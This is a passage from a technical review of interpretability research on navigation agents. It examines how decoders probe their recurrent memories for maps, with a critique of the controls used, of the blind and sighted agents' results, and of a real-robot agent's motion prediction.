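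- *Non-excursion*: the agent was not on an excursion at the earlier moment, is not on one now, and made none in between.
- *Excursion*: the earlier moment was part of an excursion.
- *Exit*: the earlier moment was in the last tenth of an excursion's steps. As the average excursion lasts 101 steps, this is typically about the last ten.

Decoded positions had larger relative errors on excursions than on the rest of the path. The exits were considerably easier to decode than the rest of the excursion, and the researchers suggest that exits work somewhat like landmarks in human and animal navigation. Another decoder, with the same design as the map decoder, marks every place the agent has visited. In the example they print, it also assigns lower confidence to an excursion than to the rest of the path.

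They conclude that the agent "forgets" excursions, and that this partly explains why an agent with a transplanted memory takes a shorter path. If the memory contains the route to the goal but not the detour into the study, nothing in it would lead the second agent to repeat that detour.

This is plausible, but measuring relative error favours the result. An excursion is a loop, so shortly afterwards the agent is often close to where it was during the excursion. Relative error is divided by this small distance, so it comes out large even if the estimate is no worse in metres. Comparing absolute errors would avoid this.

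The decoder may also be able to estimate positions on the direct path without any record of them. Every journey starts at the origin of the coordinate system, so a decoder that can read the agent's current position can place its earlier positions somewhere between there and the origin. This estimate works well if the agent walked fairly directly, and badly if it was in a side room at the time. It also works at the exit of an excursion, where the agent rejoins its main route. A memory that held only the current position could therefore produce the same ranking of the three categories, so the ranking alone doesn't show selective forgetting. The memory probably does contain more, because the current position alone is unlikely to give errors as small as 1.0 m at 100 steps.

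The agent may also still store its excursions, but in a form that a three-layer network can't read.

### What it means for the task to shape the memory

Conventional mapping software records every obstacle the robot's sensors detect, whether or not the robot will need to know about it. A recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning instead learns to keep information that helps the agent arrive sooner. Its memory has a fixed number of entries, and information that never affects a later action can fade without hurting the agent's performance.

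An agent on its way to the kitchen no longer needs the shape of the study it has left. It does need to remember where the study door is and that nothing useful lies behind it, or it might walk in again. A memory shaped by the task should therefore keep the entrance to a dead end and drop the interior, which fits the better decoding of exits quite well. Such a memory would resemble a graph of places more than a metric floor plan.

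Wijmans and colleagues go further and write that the maps depend on the agent's goal. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they never change the goal while keeping the path the same. They could lead the agent along one fixed path twice, as they did with the untrained network, and change only the goal coordinates it receives, so that the side room is a detour on the first walk and on the way to the goal on the second. If the decoder recovered the side room much better on the second walk, the goal would be shaping what the memory keeps. If it recovered the room equally badly both times, a simpler explanation would be that the network smooths any path it stores, which removes the loops.

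### What the decoder may add by itself

The first two layers of the floor-plan decoder alone have about 3.9 million weights, compared with about 5.6 million in the agent's three LSTM layers. A decoder this large might learn enough about buildings to predict much of the map without using the agent's memory.

The untrained-memory control rules out the simplest version of this objection. Both decoders have the same design and can learn the same facts about houses, so the trained agent's memory must contribute something for its decoder to score 20 points higher.

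However, it might contribute only the agent's path, which the trained network retains and the untrained one mostly loses, and no walls. The decoder could work out the rest. A crude rule, for example, could mark everything within half a metre of the path as free. If the agent follows one wall of a corridor 1 m wide, with its centre 0.1 m from the wall, the rule covers 0.6 m of the corridor and 0.4 m of solid wall, for an IoU of 0.6/1.4, or 43%. Along one wall of a room 4 m wide, the band that counts contains 2.6 m of free floor, and the IoU is 0.6/3.0, or 20%. The trained agent's 32.5% lies between these two figures.

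The memory doesn't hold the path exactly, so a rule that worked from the memory would do worse than this. But a trained decoder can use much better rules, such as widening the path more where it turns often. A simple experiment would settle the matter by giving one decoder the agent's true path alone and another the path plus the points where the agent hit something. If the path alone gave an IoU of 32.5% or more, we wouldn't need to assume that the memory contains a floor plan. If the memory did better than the path, it would have to contain something about the building besides the places the agent walked through.

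A related objection is that a powerful decoder can learn a task by itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), a paper about networks that process language. They compare decoders to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, whereas other researchers had compared them to thermometers, which just report what is there.

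In their test, the researcher trains the same kind of decoder on a second task with meaningless answers. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) gives a typical example, in which the real task is to name a word's part of speech and the control task assigns each word at random to one of 17 arbitrary labels. A decoder can learn these labels only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

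$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

If a decoder is 95% accurate on the real task and 90% on the meaningless one, its selectivity is only 5 points, and its success is weak evidence about the network under study. Hewitt and Liang found that linear decoders for parts of speech were more selective than multi-layer ones of similar accuracy.

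The test isn't always reliable. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method was 74% accurate on random labels, only about 20 points below its score on the real task. This made it look like the least selective method compared, though the paper's other results suggested the opposite. The paper questions the test's assumption that a network's internal state can't contain any information about random labels. It also describes control tasks as complementing untrained networks, not replacing them.

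Memorisation is a minor concern for the blind agent. Words can appear in both training and test data, but the map decoder is tested on buildings it has never encountered, so memorised floor plans don't directly help it. The more serious concern is that the decoder may be inferring the floor plan from the agent's path, which a test with random labels would not reveal.

A stricter control would keep the path and change the building. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a comparable control with language models that reason step by step. It trains decoders to predict whether copying an internal state into another run will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a decoder could do well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. The paper shuffles the success labels among states at the same position and trains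 control decoders on the shuffled labels. All 50 real decoders in its main analysis beat their controls.

Researchers could test the blind agent's memory by shuffling the true floor plans among journeys with nearly the same path. Control decoders trained on the shuffled plans would still learn how paths and buildings usually go together, but not the details specific to each building. The real decoder would outperform them only if the agent's memory contained some of those details.

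### Whether the agent uses what the decoder finds

Even if a better control showed a floor plan in the memory, the agent might not use it. The untrained-memory control compares only what decoders can read, so it can't show whether the agent uses the plan. The tests with shortened and transplanted memories can't show this either, because the part of the memory that helps the agent may not be the part that the map decoder reads.

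Editing the map would directly test whether the agent uses it. Researchers would change the agent's memory mid-journey until the decoder showed, for example, a doorway in a solid wall. If the agent then turned to walk through the imaginary doorway, that would show that its behaviour depends on the information the decoder extracts. As with the collision numbers, the test would need random changes of the same size as a control. Wijmans and colleagues report no such edit, and there seems to be no later one for this agent.

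Such an edit has worked in a different agent. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. A simple decoder reads from the agent's memory which squares the agent plans to step on and where it plans to push the boxes. In levels with a short route and a longer one, the researchers added the pattern for "never" to the memory at certain squares. In the examples they show, the decoded plan changed to the longer route, and the agent followed it.

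This is much stronger evidence of use than any decoding result for the blind agent, but it concerns a plan, not a map. The edit was also easier to make, because positions in the Sokoban agent's memory correspond to squares on the board, so the researchers could change one place without affecting the others. The blind agent's memory has no such layout, and its map decoder is large and non-linear. Many different changes to the memory would produce a doorway in the decoded map, and some of them might not affect what the agent relies on. If the agent ignored the imaginary doorway, it might not use a map, or the researchers might have made the wrong change.

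*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) edits a navigating agent's memory without requiring a spatial layout. The researchers looked for combinations of memory values that correlate with the agent's behaviour. When they gave the agent a memory state from a successful run, it typically finished in about 50 steps, compared with about 250 otherwise. The advantage vanished when they scrambled the correlated combinations, and they report that the remaining ones made no difference to the task. They selected these combinations for their link to behaviour, not because a decoder had found a floor plan in them. Researchers could apply the same method to the blind agent by scrambling only the combinations that the map decoder depends on.

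An edited map would also have to last. *Compact but Moving* (2026), a study of recurrent networks that simulate a small world of two objects, points out that an immediate change in a network's output doesn't show that the network can sustain the altered events. A blind agent that turns towards an imaginary doorway on the next step may only be reacting to a disturbance. It would be more convincing if researchers added an imaginary wall some way ahead and the agent still walked around it fifty steps, and fifty memory updates, later.

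## Sighted agents in simulation: why the evidence for maps is mixed

Most navigation agents have cameras, so the findings about the blind agent's memory would apply much more widely if sighted agents also stored maps. Wijmans and colleagues tested this by training their map decoder on the memory of the depth-camera agent from 2019, whose routes were within a few percent of the shortest possible length. They found no convincing evidence of a map. Other researchers have decoded some facts about the surroundings from sighted agents' memories, but the sensors were supplying most of those facts at that moment.

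### The map decoder on the depth agent

The depth agent had trained only in Gibson buildings, so Wijmans and colleagues trained and tested the decoder there. As before, they compared the trained agent's memory with that of a random-weight network. This time they scored the maps in two ways, which gave opposite results.

| Memory | IoU | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained depth agent | 40.1% | 61.8% |
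| Untrained network | 42.9% | 53.1% |

(The paper's wording leaves some doubt about the IoU column. It has the untrained network doing better, but it prints the two figures in the opposite order to the names. The other map comparisons in the paper put the trained agent's score first, so 42.9% almost certainly belongs to the untrained network.)

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the free cells that the decoder correctly marks as free, and the other cells that it correctly marks as not free. A decoder that gives every cell the same label always scores 50%. IoU gives no direct credit for a correctly marked wall, so a decoder can sometimes raise its IoU just by marking more cells as free. Here are two invented decoders, scored on an area of 100 cells of which 42 are free:

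| Decoder | Free cells marked free | Other cells marked free | IoU | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 of 42 | 21 of 58 | 25/63 = 40% | 62% |
| B | 40 of 42 | 52 of 58 | 40/94 = 43% | 53% |

Decoder B has the higher IoU even though it marks 92 of the 100 cells as free, including most of the walls, and would be useless for planning a route. The real decoders may have behaved differently, since other combinations give the same scores. But if we treat each pair of averages as the scores of a single map, the untrained network's decoder must have marked more of the area as free, whatever the true share of free floor.

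Balanced accuracy is therefore the better guide, and training raised it by about 9 points. The result is still poor. Decoder A, whose scores are roughly the same as the trained agent's, mistakes more than a third of the walls for floor. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the experiment doesn't settle whether sighted agents build metric maps, but that any such map is considerably harder to decode than the blind agent's.

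The untrained network is also a different kind of control when the agent has a camera. Its memory fades quickly but still holds a scrambled version of the last few depth images, which show some of the floor near the goal. The trained agent's memory also contains recent images, so even its 61.8% may depend little on anything it saw earlier.

An older study of maze agents, *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (2018), included a control for this problem. The researchers trained one decoder to predict the goal's location from the agent's recurrent memory and another to predict it from the 500 numbers output by the agent's image network. If only the first decoder succeeds, the information can't have come from the current image alone. Wijmans and colleagues report no such comparison for the depth agent.

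### Why a transplant would show so little

The transplant experiment worked on the blind agent because its paths left room for improvement. A blind probe agent with an empty memory had an SPL of about 0.72, so useful memories could raise it by at most about 0.28. The depth agent had an SPL of 0.969 on the Gibson validation episodes, so even a perfect memory of the building could raise it by only about 0.03. Wijmans and colleagues therefore considered the experiment infeasible for sighted agents.

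Two experiments could get around this, though Wijmans and colleagues report neither. The first would use only long, difficult journeys, on which the depth agent still makes some detours that a useful memory could remove. The second would give the depth agent's memory to a blind probe agent, which can't see the walls for itself. If this probe did much better than one with an empty memory, the depth agent must have stored something about the building. If it did no better, the depth agent probably stored little that a blind agent could use.

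### Reading simpler facts from memory

Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, looked in agents' memory for information simpler than a whole floor plan. Their method, iSEE, trains decoders to read facts from an agent's memory, identifies the memory entries the decoders rely on, and removes those entries to see whether the agent still works.

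Each agent learned either point-goal navigation or how to search for a type of object in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms. A GRU with 512 units receives the agent's processed camera image and information about the goal. For point-goal agents, this information is the current distance and direction to the goal at every step. For each task, one agent used a fixed image network that had already learned to classify photographs, and another trained a small image network from scratch. The point-goal agents reached 92.5% and 87.8% of their goals, and the object-search agents 45.8% and 12.4%.

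Good agents rarely collide or return to the same place, so their own paths contain few examples of either. Dwivedi and colleagues therefore had a person steer through the rooms, exploring them fully and bumping into things on purpose. They led every network, including untrained versions of all four agents, along these recorded paths and saved its memory at each step. This makes the agents easy to compare, but it puts them in situations they would rarely get into themselves, where their memories may not work as usual. The 20,000 test samples also come from only 42 walks, so many are nearly identical.

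The decoders are gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests, each comparing one unit of the memory with a threshold. Boosting adds up the outputs of many trees, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain. Such a decoder can detect relationships that a linear classifier would miss.

Of the facts they tested, reachability is the closest to a map. For twelve directions around the agent, 30° apart, the decoders predict whether the floor is free two, four and six grid steps away. These 36 yes-or-no predictions form a small occupancy map that turns with the agent.

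### Ranking the units and removing them

To find out which units a decoder relies on, Dwivedi and colleagues calculated Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among those who contributed to it. Let $f(S)$ be the decoder's expected output when it has only the units in the set $S$. For a memory with $M$ units, the value of unit $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!} \sum_{R} \left[ f(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - f(P_i^R) \right],$$

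where $R$ runs over every order in which one could add the units, and $P_i^R$ is the set of units that come before $i$ in that order.

Suppose a decoder estimates the chance that the way ahead is free. It outputs 0.5 with no units, 0.7 with unit A alone, 0.6 with unit B alone and 0.9 with both. Unit A adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average over the two orders, is 0.25. Unit B adds 0.1 or 0.2, so its value is 0.15. Together they account for the full rise of 0.4. With 512 units there are far too many orders to try each one, but for decision trees a method exists that computes the exact values quickly.

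These values describe the decoder, and Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the values don't show what causes the agent's behaviour. To test for causes, they fixed the highest-ranked units at their averages and let the agent navigate.

### What the point-goal agents needed

The decoders could read reachability in every direction from the point-goal agents' memories. They could also read it from untrained networks, so their success isn't evidence that the agents had learned to map their surroundings.

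Dwivedi and colleagues traced the information to its sources by disabling one sensor at a time. When they replaced the goal readings with noise, the floor in front of the agent was easier to decode than the floor behind it, as one would expect from a camera. With the ready-made image network, training for navigation didn't improve this decoding at all. When they blanked the images, the floor behind the agent was easier to decode. They suggest this is because a change in the distance to the goal shows that the agent has just moved, so the spot it came from must be free.

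In the agent with the small image network, removing 50 reachability units had almost no effect, and neither did removing 50 random units. Removing the 50 units that ranked highest for distance from the starting point reduced success and SPL almost to zero, and episodes ran to the 500-step limit. Six of those 50 units also ranked high for distance to the goal, and removing only those six caused a drastic drop in performance.

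The sensor supplies the distance to the goal afresh at every step, and the network can act on it only by passing it through the GRU. Removing the six units therefore cuts the connection between the sensor and the agent's actions, as unplugging the sensor would, and doesn't show whether the agent stores the goal in long-term memory. The reachability result doesn't establish that the agent ignores the walls, because any of the 462 remaining units could carry the same information, especially as the camera renews it at every step.

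Distance from the starting point was a more promising sign of memory, because the decoders could read it from trained agents but not from untrained ones. However, the unit that ranked highest for it hardly changed during an episode. Its variance was 4.9 × 10⁻⁹, which means it typically fluctuated by about 0.00007. A decision tree can use a difference that small because it only checks whether a value is above a threshold. The agent's own layers multiply each value by a weight, so the difference would barely affect their output. Dwivedi and colleagues suspect that the decoder combined such near-constant units with the ones for distance to the goal.

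The researchers also removed half of the units that did not matter for any of the facts they had decoded. The point-goal agent's success rate fell from 87.9% to 57.8%, and its SPL fell from 0.714 to 0.314. They conclude that these units may carry information the agent needs but that they hadn't tested for. That information could be a record of the room or many other things, and removing so many units at once may also disrupt a network generally.

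### Object search, where memory should matter more

An agent searching for an object doesn't know where the goal is, so it should benefit more from remembering where it has already looked. Dwivedi and colleagues found that training did make a difference in the better of the two object-search agents. Predictions from that agent's memory were better than those from the controls for reachable floor, the target, and whether the agent had visited its current location before.

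The decoder again recovered mostly the reachable floor that the camera could see. For the spot straight ahead, it scored a free location above a blocked one 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its predictions got worse towards the agent's back. A memory that accumulated a map would also include the floor behind the agent, which the agent has often just crossed.

Removing ten units linked to seeing the target hurt this agent's SPL much more than removing 50 random ones. Removing reachability units had a milder effect on SPL and increased the success rate, perhaps because the agent explored more.

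The decoders predicted collisions poorly for all of these networks, whereas a linear classifier could detect them almost perfectly from the blind agent's memory. A sighted agent can usually see an obstacle both before and after hitting it, so it has less need to remember the collision. In the point-goal agents with blanked images, collisions and past visits were slightly easier to decode from untrained networks than from trained ones. Training seems to have filtered out information that the sensors supplied but the task didn't require.

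In *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021) studied a stronger object-search agent in the larger Matterport3D buildings. It had colour and depth cameras and the GPS+Compass sensor, and it succeeded in 58% of test episodes when given perfect labels for the objects in view. Linear decoders could recover from its memory, though imprecisely, how much time had passed and how prominently the goal had appeared so far. They could recover almost nothing about the type of room, the distance to the goal or how long the agent had spent in its current area. For the distance, the decoders explained at best about a tenth of the variation.

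One way the agent failed was by looping through the same places or repeatedly backtracking, which Ye and colleagues interpret as forgetting. They added a training task to fix this, in which the agent had to recall its past actions, but its performance didn't change. The agent that looped had also trained on coverage prediction, a task designed to help it explore. Part of its memory had to predict how many new areas the agent was about to enter, which it could do perfectly only by remembering every area already visited.

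Coverage prediction did lengthen the memory. Ye and colleagues measured this by finding states at which the recurrent network stays almost still, and calculating how fast small disturbances around them fade. If a disturbance shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ at each step, it lasts for about

$$\tau = \left| \frac{1}{\ln |\lambda|} \right|$$

steps, which is roughly 10 for $\lambda = 0.9$ and 100 for $\lambda = 0.99$. Of the extra tasks they compared, only coverage prediction produced more long-lasting directions than a memory module trained without any. How long a network remembers therefore depends partly on what its training demands.

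### Does sight remove the need for a map?

Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that strategies like map-building emerge only when the learning problem has no "trivial" solution, and that blindness helped by ruling such solutions out. The argument is reasonable, though "trivial" is a slightly unfair word for navigating by sight. An agent that can see that the left-hand door leads into a closet gains nothing by also remembering the closet's walls. It needs memory only for things that are out of view and still affect its route, and on a nearly perfect path there are few of those.

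Recent agents that follow written directions show a similar dependence on the present. Oliveira Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, tested four agents built from large transformer networks already trained on images and text. At each decision, these agents process a sample of the images they have seen so far, rather than compressing the past into one vector. The researchers blurred some of these images, starting with the oldest, and measured the success rate.

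| Agent | Nothing blurred | Oldest 50% blurred | Oldest 90% blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 56.0% | 50.0% | 35.8% |
| DualVLN | 48.5% | 44.0% | 21.6% |
| AwareVLN | 58.2% | 49.3% | 15.7% |
| NaVILA | 50.0% | 48.5% | 14.2% |

Removing the older half of the images lowered performance by 1.5 to 9 points. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 134 episodes, so the smaller drops could be due to chance. Removing nearly everything except the current view lowered performance much more, so the agents do use their recent past. But the written directions also help them track their progress, and a point-goal agent doesn't have those.

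If the conjecture is right, narrowing an agent's view should make it store more information. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) reports that a recurrent agent builds a compact spatial representation when it sees only a 3 × 3 patch of its surroundings and so has to accumulate evidence over time. This fits the conjecture, but showing that the narrow view was responsible would require testing the same agent with a wide view.

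Lack of need can't be the whole explanation, because the object-search agents that walked in loops clearly needed a better memory and had trouble learning one. *Object Goal Navigation with Recursive Implicit Maps* (2023) also found that an ordinary recurrent memory did worse at object search than a learned map, even when the map had only one cell and held no more numbers than the recurrent memory. The ordinary agent would therefore have benefited from a better way of updating its memory.

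Ye and colleagues suggest why vision might make remembering harder. Their agent could tilt its camera and learned to look mostly at the floor, although the floor had few obstacles and the agent could have spotted distant goals by looking ahead. They propose that a plain view disturbs the memory less. In most parts of the memory, abrupt changes in the input coincided with abrupt changes in what the network stored. A blind agent's position readings change by at most 25 cm per step, so it would largely avoid this problem. Blind agents might therefore have more readable memories even if sighted agents needed maps just as much.

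### A sparser map, or one the decoder misses

A sighted agent may also store a different kind of map. Wijmans and colleagues point out that their results don't rule out something like a graph of places, with vision supplying the details as needed. Such an agent might remember that the office is a dead end and that the hall leads to the kitchen, and use its camera to detect the walls. Those two facts could save the agent a long detour, but they would hardly help a decoder label thousands of floor cells.

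The remaining possibility is that the agent stores a detailed map in a form the decoder can't read. This has happened with a transformer trained on routes through Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues concluded in 2024 that it was very far from recovering the city's street map, but *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports a highly faithful map inside the version trained on random walks. The map represents intersections as overlapping patterns across the same units, and intersections that allow the same next moves tend to have similar patterns. The model still navigates unreliably, so poor navigation doesn't prove that a network has no map. The parallel is loose, because this model works with street sequences and not camera images.

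The type of decoder matters for agents too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports decoding the layout of a grid world from a language model moving through it. A linear decoder was only 39.1% accurate, and a multi-layer one did better, but even its maps placed the agent and its goal only roughly in the right area and showed little detail about the walls. Ye and colleagues used only linear decoders, so the missing facts about rooms and visits could be present in a non-linear form. This objection applies less to Wijmans and colleagues, whose large, non-linear map decoder did much better than its control on the blind agent.

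An agent may also steer well without storing the coordinates that researchers look for. In *LCLA* (2026), one network has exact information about the goal and obstacles, and a second learns to predict the first network's internal code from camera images. Linear decoders recovered the goal's coordinates perfectly from the original code but almost not at all from the predicted one. Yet the same action layers produced the same steering direction from both codes 84.3% of the time.

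One agent can navigate better than another even though its position is harder to decode. *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016) reports that in a symmetrical maze, a decoder located a plain LSTM agent correctly 87.8% of the time, but an agent with extra navigation training only 68.5% of the time. The researchers suggest that the second agent could behave the same way in both halves of the maze, so it didn't need to distinguish them.

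### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The easiest test would be to shorten the depth agent's memory, as Wijmans and colleagues did with the blind agent. If its paths were just as short when it remembered only the last ten steps, it couldn't be relying on a map of anything it saw earlier, even if a decoder found one. If it did worse on long journeys with dead ends, it would be using older information, and the search for a map would be worth continuing. As with the blind agent, researchers would also need to train agents with a short memory from the start.

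Researchers could test whether easy perception removes the pressure to map by training otherwise identical agents with depth cameras that reach half a metre, one metre, two metres and so on. If it does, the decoded maps should get worse as the range increases. Each agent would also need a comparison decoder that uses only the current image, since a longer range puts more of the floor plan in view. If the problem is instead disturbance from the images, a simpler sensor with the same range, such as one that measures only the distance to the nearest wall in a few directions, should harm the maps less than a full depth image.

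Testing for a graph of places requires different questions. At each junction, a decoder could predict from the agent's memory which out-of-view exits the agent has already tried and which of those led nowhere. High accuracy, combined with poor occupancy maps, would be good evidence for a sparse map. Researchers could then edit the memory so that a tried exit appeared untried, and check whether the agent tried it again.

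The decoder needs to be tested on a memory known to contain a map. For example, researchers could train a depth agent with an added penalty for failing to reproduce the floor plan from its memory, then discard the part of the network that drew the plan and train the usual decoder from scratch on that agent's memory. If the decoder failed there too, its failure on the ordinary depth agent would be weak evidence that the ordinary agent's memory lacks a map. If it succeeded, the ordinary agent's 61.8% would be more likely to reflect information missing from its memory.

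## What an end-to-end agent on a real robot keeps in memory

Most of the agents discussed so far stand still while they choose an action, and many have an exact reading of their position. A fast robot has neither advantage. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) studied what an end-to-end agent learns under these conditions, using 262 episodes with a wheeled robot in a real building. The agent reached 92.5% of its goals in the main test. Its memory holds information about its own movement and nearby obstacles, and the robot seems to fail more often when the researchers repeatedly clear that memory. The evidence that it stores a map is weak, though, because its range sensors can supply nearly everything shown in the maps decoded from its memory.

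### The robot and its inputs

Bono, Poirier and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to navigate efficiently and precisely in real environments*, had designed the agent a year earlier for a robot called Rookie. All its training takes place in Habitat, and the same network then steers the robot. It receives six inputs at each decision:

- a colour image from a camera facing forward
- a range scan, which gives the distance to the nearest obstacle in many directions and comes from four depth cameras near the floor, each facing a different way
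- wheel odometry, an estimate of position and speed that the robot gets by adding up the turns of its wheels
- lidar localisation, a second estimate of position, which the robot gets by matching a laser scan to a map of the building made beforehand
- the goal's coordinates relative to the start
- the previous action

Wheel odometry is smooth, but its errors build up over the journey. Lidar localisation doesn't drift, but it updates less often and can be wrong where the walls have few distinctive features. The robot carries a map of the building for lidar localisation, but the agent receives only the resulting position, not the locations of the walls.

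The memory belongs to a two-layer GRU, which updates it by

$$m_t = F(m_{t-1},\ \text{image}_t,\ \text{scan}_t,\ g_0,\ p^{\text{wheel}}_t,\ p^{\text{lidar}}_t,\ a_{t-1}),$$

where $g_0$ is the goal, the two $p$ terms are the position estimates and $a_{t-1}$ is the previous action. A single linear layer then chooses the next action from $m_t$.

The goal's coordinates stay fixed during an episode, so the agent has to work out where the goal is relative to its current position. To help, the researchers added a second linear layer that uses the memory to predict the goal's current direction and distance, and trained it on the correct answers from the simulator. The memory therefore holds this information by design. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a legged robot with a similar aid and a harder task. The robot receives the goal's position only at the start and has no continuous external estimate of its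 own position, so part of its network learns to predict the missing spatial information from the history of its body sensors.

### Training with realistic motion

Habitat normally moves an agent to its next position instantly. Researchers who put such agents on robots usually let a separate controller carry out each 25 cm step or 10° turn, and the robot stops in between. The agent of Bono and colleagues chooses an action three times a second while the robot keeps moving. It chooses among 28 combinations of turning speed and forward speed, which can be up to 1 m/s. Janny and colleagues capped the forward speed at 0.7 m/s on the real robot, which still lets it travel 23 cm between decisions.

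To prepare the agent for how the real robot moves, Bono and colleagues recorded the robot speeding up, braking and turning, fitted a motion model with eight parameters to the recordings, and built the model into the simulator. Janny and colleagues compared agents trained with and without the motion model.

| Training | Success, new simulated homes | Success, simulated test building | Success, real test building | SPL, real test building |
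|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four standard actions, instant motion | 29.1% | 10.0% | 0% | 0 |
| 28 speed combinations, instant motion | 27.6% | 25.0% | 10.0% | 0.053 |
| 28 speed combinations, realistic motion | 97.6% | 100% | 92.5% | 0.611 |

The simulated tests all used realistic motion, which the first two agents had never encountered. The 92.5% is an average over four rounds of the same 20 journeys, all in one building. The successful paths on the robot were about 50% longer than necessary, whereas in the simulated copy of the building the SPL was 0.821.

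Bono and colleagues' robot had reached only 40% of its goals. Janny and colleagues trained for 500 million steps instead of 200 million, changed how angles enter the network, and randomly altered the camera images during testing as well as training. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because they count a stop within 1 m of the goal as a success on the real robot, while Bono and colleagues give a margin of 0.2 m.

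### Prediction and correction

A robot can estimate its position from its sensors alone, or from its past commands and a model of how it responds to them. Engineers often combine the two in a Kalman filter, which first predicts the new position and then corrects the prediction. In one dimension, the two steps are

$$\hat{x}^-_t = \hat{x}_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad \hat{x}_t = \hat{x}^-_t + K\,(z_t - \hat{x}^-_t), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_z^2}.$$

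Here $u_t$ is the distance the last command should have produced, and $z_t$ is the sensor's reading of the position. $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_z$ are the typical errors of the prediction and the sensor, and $K$ is the weight the filter gives to the sensor.

Suppose the robot starts at 0 and drives at 0.6 m/s for a third of a second. The model predicts 0.20 m, but the wheel sensor reads 0.16 m. If the prediction is typically 4 cm off and the sensor 2 cm, then $K = 16/20 = 0.8$ and the filter's estimate is 0.168 m. On a slippery floor, where the sensor might be 8 cm off, $K$ falls to 0.2 and the estimate is 0.192 m.

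The GRU combines its old memory with the last action and the new readings, so it has the inputs these steps need, although nobody programmed the steps into it. Janny and colleagues tested whether training had turned the GRU into something like a Kalman filter.

### Disturbing the motion and the odometry

An agent that predicts its movement should do worse when the robot responds differently than it did in training, and an agent that uses position readings (odometry) to correct its predictions should do worse when those readings are wrong. In simulation, Janny and colleagues changed the robot's response time, damping and top speed, and separately added noise to the odometry.

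The researchers needed a common unit to compare disturbances such as a slower response and a noisier sensor, so they ran 1,000 five-second action sequences in both the normal and the disturbed simulator. The average distance between each sequence's two paths, which they call "distance to belief", gives the size of any disturbance in metres. They then compared how much the success rate fell for disturbances of the same size.

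Noise in the odometry reduced performance the most. Changes in response time and damping had almost as large an effect on the agent trained with realistic motion. Janny and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent both predicts its movement and relies heavily on its sensors to correct the prediction.

The odometry result is unsurprising, because the agent needs its own position to know where the goal is. The motion result shows that the agent's behaviour suits this particular robot, but the agent could achieve this without predicting anything. For example, it might learn to start braking half a metre before the goal, a rule that works with the robot's usual brakes but fails with slower ones.

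Slower brakes also make the task harder, as the researchers acknowledge. To address this, they trained another agent under many different motion settings and gave it a description of the current ones. This agent regained some of the lost performance, so part of the original loss must have occurred because the first agent was unprepared for the change.

A test on the real robot fits less well with precise forecasting. In training, the delay between an observation and the resulting action was 333 milliseconds. On the robot, the researchers varied it between 130 and 325 milliseconds, and the agent still reached 13 or 14 of 14 goals each time. At 0.7 m/s, an agent that always planned for the training delay would misjudge its position by up to 14 cm when the delay was 130 milliseconds. The agent either adjusts for errors of that size or doesn't need to be that accurate, which is quite possible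 because it is allowed to stop a metre from the goal.

*Out of the box robot navigation and spatial AI*, by NAVER LABS Europe, which developed the agent, goes further and states that the agent discovered a model of the robot's dynamics and uses it to predict the robot's next position. The disturbance tests make this plausible, but they don't rule out that the agent relies on a set of well-tuned reactions instead.

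### Decoding the robot's future position

Janny and colleagues also looked for predictions in the memory itself. They trained decoders to read the robot's future positions from it, up to 20 decisions (about 6 seconds) ahead, and tested the decoders on 39,000 simulated trajectories in buildings not used in training.

| Decoder | Average position error |
|---|---|
| Linear, from the memory alone | 0.77 m |
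| Linear, from the memory, the goal and one action | 0.44 m |
| The agent's own GRU, run forward without new observations | 0.56 m |

The robot could travel 6.7 m in that time at the simulated top speed, so an error of 0.77 m is fairly small. The blind agent's future position was much harder to decode, but this agent has a range scan that often shows where the floor is free, and so where the robot is likely to go.

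The extra action in the second row, which the researchers call the "previous" one, is the action just before the moment being predicted. For a prediction 20 decisions ahead, the robot takes that action 19 decisions after the memory was recorded. If the robot is standing still at that point, for example, it has probably reached the goal, and the decoder could estimate its position from the goal's coordinates, which it also receives. The 0.44 m figure therefore can't be credited to the memory alone.

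The third row is closest to the prediction step of a Kalman filter. The GRU keeps updating its memory without new observations, and a decoder estimates the position from that memory. The agent never runs its GRU this way while navigating. Janny and colleagues call the results "lukewarm".

They conclude that the memory contains a short-term plan, because predicting a position also requires predicting the actions that lead there. They may be right, but the table compares the decoders only with one another. It would be useful to compare them also with a simple rule that assumes the robot will continue at its present speed along the free floor towards the goal. The memory receives the speed, goal and range scan at every decision, so if this rule were also about 0.8 m off, there would be no need to assume a plan.

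### Emptying the memory on the real robot

To test whether the agent needs older information, Janny and colleagues cleared its memory at regular intervals while the robot was driving. Each time, they also took the robot's current position as a new starting point and recalculated the goal's coordinates from there, because otherwise the robot would have lost track of the goal as well as the building.

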